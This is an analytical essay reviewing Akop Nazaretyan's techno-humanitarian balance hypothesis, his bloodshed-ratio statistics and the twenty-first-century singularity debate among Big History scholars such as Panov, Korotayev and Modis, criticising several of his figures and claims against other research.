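The fullest historical case begins in the twelfth and eleventh centuries BCE, when iron production spread from the Middle East, the Caucasus and the eastern Mediterranean. In Nazaretyan's account, bronze weapons had been expensive, heavy and fragile, so small armies of strong professionals did the fighting. Iron weapons were cheaper, lighter and more durable, so rulers could arm all their men. But the rulers kept the values of the Bronze Age, and boasted to their gods in stone inscriptions about the towns they had burned and the enemies they had killed. Men died so fast that the most advanced states were in danger.

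The response was what the German philosopher Karl Jaspers called the Axial Age, the centuries around 500 BCE that produced the Hebrew prophets, the Buddha, Confucius and Socrates. People began to judge actions by universal ideas of good and evil, and conscience partly replaced the fear of gods. Commanders took pride in achieving their aims rather than in the number of dead. When the Persian king Cyrus captured Babylon in 539 BCE, he announced that he had come to protect its people and gods from their own bad king. In *The Persians*, Aeschylus showed the Athenians a war from the point of view of the enemy they had just beaten.

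Jaspers had wondered why such similar changes occurred so far apart at about the same time. Nazaretyan's answer was a shared military crisis, and skeletal evidence gives it some support. In *Violence Trends in the Ancient Middle East between 12,000 and 400 BCE* (2023), Joerg Baten, Giacomo Benati and Arkadiusz Sołtysiak examined records of head injuries and weapon wounds in more than 3,500 skeletons. Violence fell during the early and middle Bronze Age and rose again between 1500 and 400 BCE. Nazaretyan would expect this rise, but the period starts about three centuries before iron weapons spread. The highest peak came much earlier, between about 4500 and 3300 BCE, when people had no iron weapons and few bronze ones.

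Historians would dispute several steps in this argument. Early iron was often softer than good bronze, and its main advantage was that ore was plentiful. Robert Drews argued in *The End of the Bronze Age* (1993) that massed infantry with new types of sword and javelin had overcome chariot armies by about 1200 BCE, when most of those weapons were still bronze. Assyria, whose kings left the most famous boasts of cruelty, built a standing professional army in the eighth century BCE, the opposite of the change Nazaretyan describes. Kings had also boasted of mass killing long before iron weapons. In the twenty-third century BCE, Rimush of Akkad claimed to have killed or captured tens of thousands of enemies.

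Cyrus was less original than Nazaretyan thought. Amélie Kuhrt showed in *The Cyrus Cylinder and Achaemenid Imperial Policy* (1983) that Cyrus's proclamation followed an old Mesopotamian pattern, in which a conqueror honours the local god and blames the previous king.

China presents the most serious difficulty. Confucius died in 479 BCE, when iron weapons were still rare there, and the soldiers of the Terracotta Army, buried more than 250 years later, carried bronze ones. The worst bloodshed also came after Confucius. In the fourth century BCE the state of Qin began to promote soldiers by the number of heads they took, so the number of victims was becoming a more important measure of success. In China, at least, iron cannot have caused the moral change, and that change did not soon reduce the killing.

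Even the clustering in time is doubtful. In *A Systematic Assessment of "Axial Age" Proposals Using Global Comparative Historical Evidence* (2018), Daniel Mullins, Daniel Hoyer and colleagues compared societies across Europe, Asia and North Africa. They found no single age of transformation, and they found that many supposedly axial ideas had appeared earlier or elsewhere.

A looser version of Nazaretyan's claim, that war helped to produce moral religion, is better supported. In *Explaining the Rise of Moralizing Religions* (2022), Peter Turchin and colleagues tested several explanations on a large historical database and found that warfare between groups had played a major part in the spread of beliefs in gods who punish wrongdoing. If they are right, this happened over a longer period than the Iron Age, and iron was not the trigger. Their result doesn't show that moral religion then made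 war less deadly, which Nazaretyan's argument also requires.

### The bloodshed ratio

Nazaretyan wanted a consequence of the hypothesis that he could check with numbers. If restraint has kept up with weapons, the proportion of people who die by violence should not have grown over the centuries, even though weapons have become deadlier and people live closer together. He measured it with the bloodshed ratio, the average number of killings k in a period divided by the population p:

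BR = k(Δt) / p(Δt)

For a whole century he added the victims of war (wv), political repression (rv) and everyday violence (ev), and divided by the sum of the world's population at the beginning, middle and end of the century:

BR = (wv + rv + ev) / (p₁ + p₂ + p₃)

In the twentieth century the three populations were about 1.6, 2.5 and 6 billion, which add up to his total of 10.1 billion. Nazaretyan put the century's war deaths at 100 to 120 million, including indirect ones. Using the midpoint of 110 million, the ratio for war alone is 110 / 10,100, or about 1.1 per cent. For the nineteenth century he used 35 million deaths and a population total of 3 billion, which gives about 1.2 per cent. He thought the eighteenth century was probably similar and the fourteenth to seventeenth centuries worse, but the 2009 paper gives no totals for them. In 2014 he put the share of war victims through history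 at 1 to 5 per cent, declining very slowly and unsteadily.

The comparison between the nineteenth and twentieth centuries depends on the population figure. The usual estimates for 1800, 1850 and 1900 add up to about 3.9 billion, which makes 35 million war deaths only 0.9 per cent and the twentieth century the bloodier of the two. The figure of 35 million for all the nineteenth century's wars may also be too low, since the Taiping Rebellion in China (1850–64) alone killed perhaps 20 million people or more. That rebellion is also hard to reconcile with Nazaretyan's choice of Confucian China as the textbook example of a society with more restraint than its technology required.

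Within Europe the change was far larger than any such error. Nazaretyan counted 5.5 million European war deaths in the nineteenth century and more than 70 million in the twentieth. With the usual population estimates, Europe's ratio rose from about 0.6 to over 4 per cent. He explained the rise as a crisis that Europeans had delayed by expanding into colonies until there was nowhere left to expand. He expected similar peaks between the twelfth and sixth centuries BCE and between the twelfth and seventeenth centuries CE. But because the theory allows peaks that last six centuries, two centuries of data provide little evidence for or against it.

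Nazaretyan's total for all violence in the twentieth century, 4 to 5 per cent, doesn't fit his other figures. He wrote that war, repression and everyday violence killed roughly equal numbers, which would make the total a little over 3 per cent. Even that is probably too high. It implies more than a million everyday killings a year, but the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime counted 458,000 homicides in 2021, when the world's population was more than twice its twentieth-century average. A lower modern figure would help his argument, because it would make any decline steeper.

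He also overstated some earlier bloodshed. He wrote that the Thirty Years' War killed 80 to 90 per cent of adult men in Central Europe. Most modern estimates put the total population loss in the Holy Roman Empire at about 15 to 35 per cent, and disease caused most of it.

The best evidence for a decline concerns everyday violence. In *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime* (2003), Manuel Eisner assembled local records from western Europe and found that homicide fell from 20–40 killings per 100,000 people a year in the late Middle Ages to about 1 in the mid-twentieth century. Firearms spread over the same period, as Nazaretyan's hypothesis would predict.

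### How violent was prehistory?

The case for a long decline in violent deaths rests mainly on the contrast with the Stone Age. Nazaretyan argued that Palaeolithic and post-industrial societies differ by orders of magnitude, so errors in the data hardly matter. A difference that large is possible if the modern society is a peaceful country such as Denmark. But he put the ratio of violent deaths for the whole twentieth century at 4 to 5 per cent. A Stone Age ratio ten times higher would be 40 to 50 per cent, and one a hundred times higher is impossible because it would exceed 100 per cent.

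Nazaretyan relied on statements that murder was a leading cause of death in small societies. He also claimed that the Soviet Union was the only country in the Second World War to lose a larger share of its people than Aboriginal tribes usually lost in their wars. That cannot be right, because Poland lost a larger share than the Soviet Union.

Samuel Bowles gave better support to high estimates of violent death among hunter-gatherers in *Did Warfare among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?* (2009). He found that war accounted for about 14 per cent of deaths on average in a set of archaeological sites and recent hunter-gatherer groups. Brian Ferguson objected in *Pinker's List* (2013) that such collections overrepresent violent sites, because archaeologists write about massacres more often than about cemeteries with no signs of violence.

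José María Gómez and colleagues avoided that problem in *The Phylogenetic Roots of Human Lethal Violence* (2016). They compared more than a thousand species of mammal and inferred from the rates among our relatives that about 2 per cent of the first humans were killed by other humans. The archaeological evidence for the Palaeolithic roughly matched this, and rates rose well above that only in later societies. If this is right, violence increased for thousands of years before it fell, and the Palaeolithic rate was below Nazaretyan's figure for the twentieth century.

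Genetic evidence has also overturned one of his claims about the start of farming. Nazaretyan cited findings that most modern Europeans descend from the continent's ancient hunters. He inferred that, for the first time, a new way of life had prevailed by persuading people instead of removing them. Ancient DNA has since shown that farmers from Anatolia largely replaced the hunters in much of Europe. This doesn't mean the farmers killed the hunters, but peaceful conversion is no longer the natural explanation.

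Another objection concerns the meaning of the death rates rather than their accuracy. In *Annual War Deaths in Small-Scale versus State Societies Scale with Population Size Rather than Violence* (2017), Dean Falk and Charles Hildebolt argued that small groups lose a larger share of their members simply because they are small. A raid that kills five people in a band of fifty kills a tenth of it, while a country of fifty million would have to lose five million people to lose the same share. Nazaretyan could have accepted much of this. Korotayev reports that he didn't claim people had become less aggressive, only that societies had found ways to divert aggression. A falling death rate benefits people whatever its cause, but if it fell only because populations grew, it isn't evidence that morals have improved.

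### Rare and enormous wars

A few wars account for most war deaths, which makes any average unreliable. The Second World War accounts for some 65 million of the 110 million war deaths Nazaretyan counts in the twentieth century. Without it, the century's ratio for war would be about 0.45 per cent. If the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had led to a nuclear war with 300 million dead, the ratio would be 4 per cent, even though public morality just before the crisis would have been the same.

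In *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018), Aaron Clauset analysed 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and found that the quiet period since 1945 could be an ordinary lull. It would have to last another 100 to 140 years to stand out from chance. Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Nygård used a different method on similar data in *Statistical Sightings of Better Angels* (2020) but found a change, most likely around 1965, after which wars tended to kill fewer people. There may be a real decline in recent decades, but a few decades are much too short to establish a trend over millennia.

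Recent wars haven't settled the matter. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted more than 230,000 deaths from organised violence in 2022, mainly from the wars in Ethiopia and Ukraine. That is about 3 per 100,000 people, compared with a twentieth-century average of about 33 per 100,000 a year in Nazaretyan's figures, although his include indirect deaths and Uppsala's don't. Even in a bad year, the rate was well below that average, as it had been for long stretches of the nineteenth century.

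### Only survivors are left to study

In hindsight, one can easily credit any surviving society with adequate restraint, just as one can with redundant diversity, so the idea is open to a charge of circularity. Nazaretyan's best answer is the bloodshed ratio, because one can count the dead without knowing whether a society later collapsed. He also listed symptoms that should appear before a crisis, such as euphoria and a taste for easy wars.

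The ratio removes only part of the problem, because only a species that had not destroyed itself, even if by luck, could calculate it. A fair test would include societies that collapsed. Researchers could score the weapons, laws and official rhetoric of many ancient states at fixed dates, without looking at what happened next, and then check whether the unbalanced ones collapsed sooner. Historical databases like the one Turchin's group used make this feasible.

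### David Christian's question

David Christian, the historian who gave Big History its name, recalled in *Akop Nazaretyan passed away* (2019) that it took him many years to understand the techno-humanitarian balance fully. He always pressed Nazaretyan on its evolutionary mechanisms, "perhaps because I did not fully understand them myself". The mechanisms matter because a society's need for more restraint doesn't explain how it develops that restraint.

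Nazaretyan's answer was selection between societies. Those whose aggression exceeded their restraint destroyed themselves or the land they lived on, while the rest survived, keeping their own customs and remembering the others' disasters. This could work in principle, but slowly. In *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?* (1995), Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson used the rate at which groups died out in New Guinea to estimate that a helpful custom would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread in this way. The centuries between the first iron weapons and the moral teachers are just about long enough.

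Selection can also favour societies with less restraint. A state is better able to win wars if it treats its own people with restraint, but it may lose them if it treats its neighbours the same way. Assyria terrorised the Middle East for some three centuries before its enemies destroyed it, and Qin, which gave rewards for severed heads, conquered all of China. Nazaretyan could fairly have cited the collapse of Qin's dynasty within fifteen years as support, but the unified empire outlived the dynasty. Another explanation for falling death rates is that conquerors built larger states and then stopped their subjects from fighting one another to protect tax revenue. Peace within a state would then be a by-product of conquest and would not require an earlier change in conscience.

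Selection cannot explain restraint over nuclear weapons. They have existed for only eighty years, and no nuclear power has destroyed itself and left more careful rivals to survive. If restraint has grown, people must have learnt it from fear and near misses. There is some evidence that they can learn this way, since the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests in August 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis.

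## Big History colleagues and the twenty-first-century singularity

Christian's question about mechanisms came out of a long friendship with Nazaretyan. In *Akop Nazaretyan passed away*, he recalls that they wrote to each other for some years before meeting near the Kremlin, where they argued in a mixture of English and Russian. Both had published on Big History in 1991, Christian in an article and Nazaretyan in *Intelligence in the Universe*.

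### Energy and information

Nazaretyan (2005), in *Big (Universal) History Paradigm*, complained that most Western authors explained the growth of complexity by flows of matter and energy and treated the mind as a by-product with no effects of its own. He made the same contrast that year in *Western and Russian Traditions of Big History*. His argument starts from sustainable non-equilibrium. An organism in that state must take energy from its surroundings while others try to take energy from it, so it needs information about where food and enemies are. A bacterium that swims towards sugar uses very little energy for sensing, but sensing determines whether it eats. On this view, better handling of information is a cause of growing complexity as well as a result.

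Nazaretyan thought that Russians had seen this sooner because they had read different books. Alexander Bogdanov, a founder of systems theory, wrote about non-equilibrium systems in the 1910s, and Bauer and Prigogine developed the idea. Erich Jantsch then applied it to all of cosmic history in *The Self-Organizing Universe* (1980), a book that none of Nazaretyan's Western colleagues had heard of. "Russian" is a loose label for this tradition, since Prigogine worked in Belgium and Jantsch was Austrian. Nazaretyan also overstated the contrast with the West. In *Maps of Time* (2004), Christian explained human history largely by "collective learning", the ability to share knowledge and store it across generations, which gives information a causal role. Nazaretyan acknowledged, though, that the book paid more attention to systems far from equilibrium than Christian's earlier papers had.

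### The journal and the center

Nazaretyan's journal, Historical Psychology & Sociology (the Russian title adds "of History"), first came out in 2008 and appears twice a year. Its editors are now Yuri Lyubimov and Leonid Grinin. According to the notice *Eurasian Center for Big History & System Forecasting* (2012), the Institute of Oriental Studies founded the center on 25 May 2011. Nazaretyan, its director, later gave the year as 2010, but the notice was written closer to the event and gives a full date. The center took on research, textbooks, political consulting and forecasting.

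The notice names Nazaretyan, Grinin and Korotayev as its contacts. Nazaretyan supplied the theory of crises and the psychology. Grinin, a philosopher of history, studied the stages of social and technological development and edited many of the group's publications. Korotayev built mathematical models of population and economic growth. Barry Rodrigue, an American scholar affiliated with the center, linked the center to the International Big History Association, which began in 2010. He also edited a three-volume anthology with Grinin and Korotayev.

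### Panov's shrinking intervals

Panov came to Nazaretyan's work through the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, which he took up in 2002. *Civilization Crises* overwhelmed him, and he writes that he felt like a complete idiot for not having seen it all before. He then read the 1991 book, which already proposed a single law of acceleration for biological and social evolution, and set out to calculate it.

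Panov listed twenty phase transitions, from the origin of life to the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991, and found that the intervals between them shrank by a roughly constant factor. He presented the result at the State Astronomical Institute in Moscow in November 2003. For the human part of the list, he drew partly on Nazaretyan's record of crises. Nazaretyan then cited the result as support for his theory, although his choice of crises had helped to produce it.

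Dobrolyubov, a later writer on the subject, gives the formula as:

tₙ = t* − T / αⁿ

Here tₙ is the date of transition n, α is the factor by which the intervals shrink, t* is the date when they reach zero, and T is the time from the first transition to t*. In *The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History*, Korotayev (2017) gives Panov's values as α = 2.67 and t* = 2004.

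Suppose T is 4 billion years. The first interval is then about 2.5 billion years, the second 940 million and the third 350 million. Each transition uses up some 63 per cent of the time that is left, so the intervals add up to a finite total:

2.5 billion / (1 − 1/2.67) = 4 billion years

An endless series of transitions would therefore fit into the 4 billion years before 2004, and none could come after that date, which is the singularity. The table compares some of the formula's dates with those on Panov's list, in years before 2004.

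| n | Transition | Formula | Panov's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oxygen crisis | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion |
| 2 | Cambrian explosion | 560 million | 510–590 million |
| 4 | End of the dinosaurs | 79 million | 66 million |
| 7 | First stone tools | 4.1 million | 1.6–2.0 million |
| 12 | Farming | 30,000 | 9,000–12,000 |
| 16 | Printing, early manufacture | 600 | 450–550 |
| 18 | Information revolution | 84 | 54 |

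The formula follows the general pace over an enormous range, but it misses some dates by a factor of two or three. Adjusting T would spread the errors more evenly. The exact match for the oxygen crisis is misleading because Panov's date for it is wrong. Geologists date the crisis to about 2.35 billion years ago, which makes the first interval about 1.65 billion years and the second about 1.8 billion, so the intervals grow at the start of the series.

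### Korotayev's re-analysis

In Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, and again in Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, Korotayev fitted the list in a different way. He divided one by each interval to get the frequency of transitions, y, and looked for the end date that gave the best curve. For Panov's list he obtained, with slight rounding:

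y = 1.9 / (2027 − t)

This gives about one transition per century in 1827, two centuries before the end date, and about one per thousand years in 27 CE.

Korotayev at first distrusted such lists and had many complaints about how their compilers chose and dated events. He changed his mind after analysing a second list, by the physicist Theodore Modis, which the American inventor Ray Kurzweil had used in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Modis and Panov had worked independently and had no source in common, yet Modis's list gave almost the same equation as Panov's, with an end date of 2029.

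A third series pointed to the same time. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot had shown in *Doomsday* (1960) that world population since the time of Christ had followed a similar curve, which would reach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Korotayev sees no reason to expect this, because population growth began to fall below the curve in the early 1970s. He therefore reads a singularity as a sign that acceleration is about to give way to a long slowdown. He thinks the slowdown in evolution as a whole also began some decades before the calculated date.

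Nazaretyan wrote that Panov, Kurzweil and the Australian economist Graeme Snooks had extended the curve and agreed almost unanimously on a singularity in the middle of the twenty-first century. Korotayev objects that Snooks did not calculate a singularity. Kurzweil believed that the growth was exponential, which means it would never reach infinity at a finite date. Panov put the singularity at 2004 and soon turned to studying why science and technology were slowing down. Nazaretyan's mid-century date therefore had much less mathematical support than he claimed.

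### Does the choice of events create the curve?

Korotayev's equation accounts for 99.9 per cent of the variation in the frequencies on a logarithmic scale. An almost random list of events could do nearly as well, so this fit is not conclusive. In the equation, the frequency is about 2 divided by the time left, so each event comes roughly halfway between the previous one and the end date. If someone picked each new event at random, anywhere from a third to two-thirds of the way to the end, the same kind of curve would still account for about 99.8 per cent of the variation over a range from billions of years down to decades.

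The close fit therefore shows mainly that the compilers included more and more events as they approached their own time. People do this naturally, because they know more about the recent past and care more about their own ancestors. Panov's list begins with all life, narrows to apes and then to humans, and ends largely in Europe and the Mediterranean. It includes the fall of the Western Roman Empire, which meant nothing to people in the Americas.

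Korotayev replies that Modis and Panov worked separately. But two people can use different books and still look back from the same point in history. Their lists also differ greatly for the period between 400 million and 150,000 years ago. Korotayev takes the similar curves as evidence of a law that holds despite these differences, but we would equally expect similar curves if they resulted from the way people choose events. A better test would set a rule for what counts as a transition before anyone collected dates, and apply it to several lines of descent, including some that did not lead to humans.

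The population data are stronger evidence than the lists of events, because nobody chose which people to count, but they cover thousands of years rather than billions. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, also deny that the two kinds of data show the same process. In the lists of events, the curve describes how often something new happens, while in the population data it describes the number of people. The three physicists modelled evolution as the recombination of existing elements and needed different assumptions for the two cases.

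Their own fits put the singularity at 2016 for Panov's list, give or take about 3 years, and at 2058 for Modis's, give or take about 18. They attribute much of the uncertainty to the choice of the last event. They also note that events come one at a time, whereas the equation treats change as continuous. When they calculated Modis's series step by step, they got new milestones in about 2045 and 2065, the second after the supposed singularity.

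Modis himself rejects the singularity. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024), he fits an S-shaped curve to his list of milestones and expects the next ones in about 2033 and 2078. An exponential curve would have produced five milestones between 2009 and 2021, and he saw none. However, he was updating his work for a talk in 2021, and a list compiled today would probably include the recent advances in AI. Even so, a transition in the 2020s would come too late for Panov's original series, which ended in 2004.

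Nazaretyan also used the curve to argue that crises had internal causes. He reasoned that outside accidents couldn't explain the transitions, because continents had drifted and meteorites had fallen at irregular times, while the transitions followed a regular pattern. The end of the dinosaurs is a clear counterexample. There is very strong evidence that an asteroid caused it 66 million years ago, and life on Earth had no influence on when the asteroid hit. If an accident can fit the curve this well, a good fit cannot show that the other transitions had internal causes.

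### Three paths through the turning point

Nazaretyan developed the forecast in *Nonlinear Future*, first published in 2013. His paper *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle* (2017) adapts parts of the book's 2015 edition. He argued that evolution could not keep accelerating past the singularity, so this century would bring a change comparable to the origin of life. He called this change a polyfurcation, a turning point from which history can take several very different paths.

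Nazaretyan (2018), in *The Polyfurcation Century*, describes three attractors, the term in synergetics for states towards which a system tends. In the "simple" attractor, humans destroy their civilisation and eventually the biosphere, and the Earth becomes as lifeless as the Moon. This could take days or thousands of years, and most people might not notice when the decline began. In the "horizontal" one, people retreat into virtual reality and development stops. The pause might be long, but he thought it would end in decay. In the "vertical" one, intelligence spreads beyond the Earth and begins to influence the cosmos, though the minds that do so may no longer be human in body or character.

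In 2003 the British astronomer Martin Rees put civilisation's chance of surviving the century at 50 per cent. Nazaretyan thought much the same at the time, but by 2017 he found that estimate "too optimistic". He had taken hope from the first decade of the century, when violence killed about 500,000 people a year, or roughly 7 in every 100,000. From 2011 he saw a new taste for small wars, poorer political leadership and a weakening of international law. He also feared that destructive technology was becoming cheap enough for small groups to use.

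Another of his warnings was much less convincing. He wrote that medicine was letting harmful mutations accumulate, and that a linear extrapolation showed they could irreversibly damage human brains by about 2050. But that date was little more than one generation away, and mutations accumulate over many generations.

The forecast of a dangerous century doesn't depend on Panov's curve. Nuclear weapons and engineered diseases would be just as dangerous if the intervals between phase transitions had never shrunk. The curve adds only the claim that the outcome will be decided soon and permanently, which is the least supported part of the forecast.

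### "Them" and "us"

Nazaretyan thought the outcome depended on what gives people's lives meaning. In his view, religions, nations and classes had always kept the peace among their members by giving them a common enemy. He considered this a real achievement because it reduced killing within the group, but also a case of delayed dysfunction, since with modern weapons no group can safely direct its aggression outwards. He criticised secular ideologies as well as religious ones, and thought that liberal democracy too had lost its power to motivate people. He called it absurd to speak of a national destiny separate from that of world civilisation. He found that leading politicians regularly paired words such as "union" with "against" in their speeches.

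He proposed a common cause instead. He cited the Robbers Cave experiment of 1954, in which Muzafer Sherif and colleagues divided 22 boys at an Oklahoma summer camp into two groups and had them compete until they became hostile. Contact alone didn't help. The hostility eased when the boys had to work together on problems neither group could solve by itself, such as restoring the camp's water supply. The experimenters had arranged these problems, though, and nobody can arrange similar ones for the world's governments.

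Nazaretyan also pointed to the nuclear agreements of the 1960s and later environmental measures, which brought countries together without a common enemy. These are better evidence that a common cause can work. But the governments that signed the test ban kept their national loyalties, and the superpowers remained hostile to each other. Countries may be able to cooperate against a shared danger without giving up the division between "them" and "us", which is a less demanding condition for survival than the one Nazaretyan set.

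Late in 2016 the Global Challenges Foundation in Stockholm asked Nazaretyan for a paper on the century's dangers. He proposed an international network of clubs and public universities that would teach Big History, the history of technology and restraint, and forecasting. He thought it could take half a year to organise and begin in earnest a year later. He offered no evidence that studying Big History makes people less hostile to their neighbours. His own history of ideologies suggests that a cosmopolitan creed could also divide people, since he observed that whenever one creed had spread over a large region, its followers split into new hostile camps.

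### What he said about artificial intelligence

Artificial intelligence had a small place in these writings. Kurzweil expected machine intelligence to bring about the singularity, but Nazaretyan mentioned machines mainly as a possible new physical basis for the mind. *The Polyfurcation Century* gives "man-machine structures" as an example of the changes a cosmic future would require. He also cited the computer engineer Bill Joy's warning that knowledge was replacing large weapons programmes as the means of mass destruction, but applied it to new technologies in general.

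In 2017, Nazaretyan made two conflicting remarks about how an intelligence combining people and machines might behave. In *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, he suspected that even this "post-human" intelligence might need an enemy to hold it together. In an article for the International Big History Association's *Origins*, he suggested that combining people and machines, along with genetic engineering, might make loyalty to one group against another senseless. He didn't explain what would determine the outcome. In these papers, he also didn't discuss machines with aims of their own or how people might control them.

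### The debate after Nazaretyan's death

Korotayev and the American researcher David LePoire included a chapter by Nazaretyan in *The 21st Century Singularity and Global Futures* (2020), alongside work by Panov, Grinin and Modis. Harper (2020), in *Fresh Look at the Global History*, praised the collection as a model of serious scholarship on a subject that attracts much speculation. But Bellina and colleagues, who cite Nazaretyan among the Big History authors who expect a great transition at the singularity, consider such forecasts closer to philosophical speculation than to science.

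His collaborators still study the question, though they have mostly given up his answer. Panov has since asked what a civilisation might be like after the singularity, when the old pattern of acceleration no longer holds. Grinin expects a new burst of technological growth before any lasting slowdown. In *A Quantitative Analysis of Worldwide Long-Term Technology Growth* (2020), he, Anton Grinin and Korotayev forecast that the burst would begin in the 2030s and fade towards the end of the century, partly because populations are ageing.

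Korotayev still held in 2025 that the singularity marks the start of a slowdown. The fall in population growth supports him, but the studies he cites for a slowdown in technology date from 2020 or earlier, before the latest advances in AI. His own calculation from Panov's list puts the singularity in 2027, but reaching that year will do little to settle whether he is right unless researchers first agree on how to measure the pace of change.
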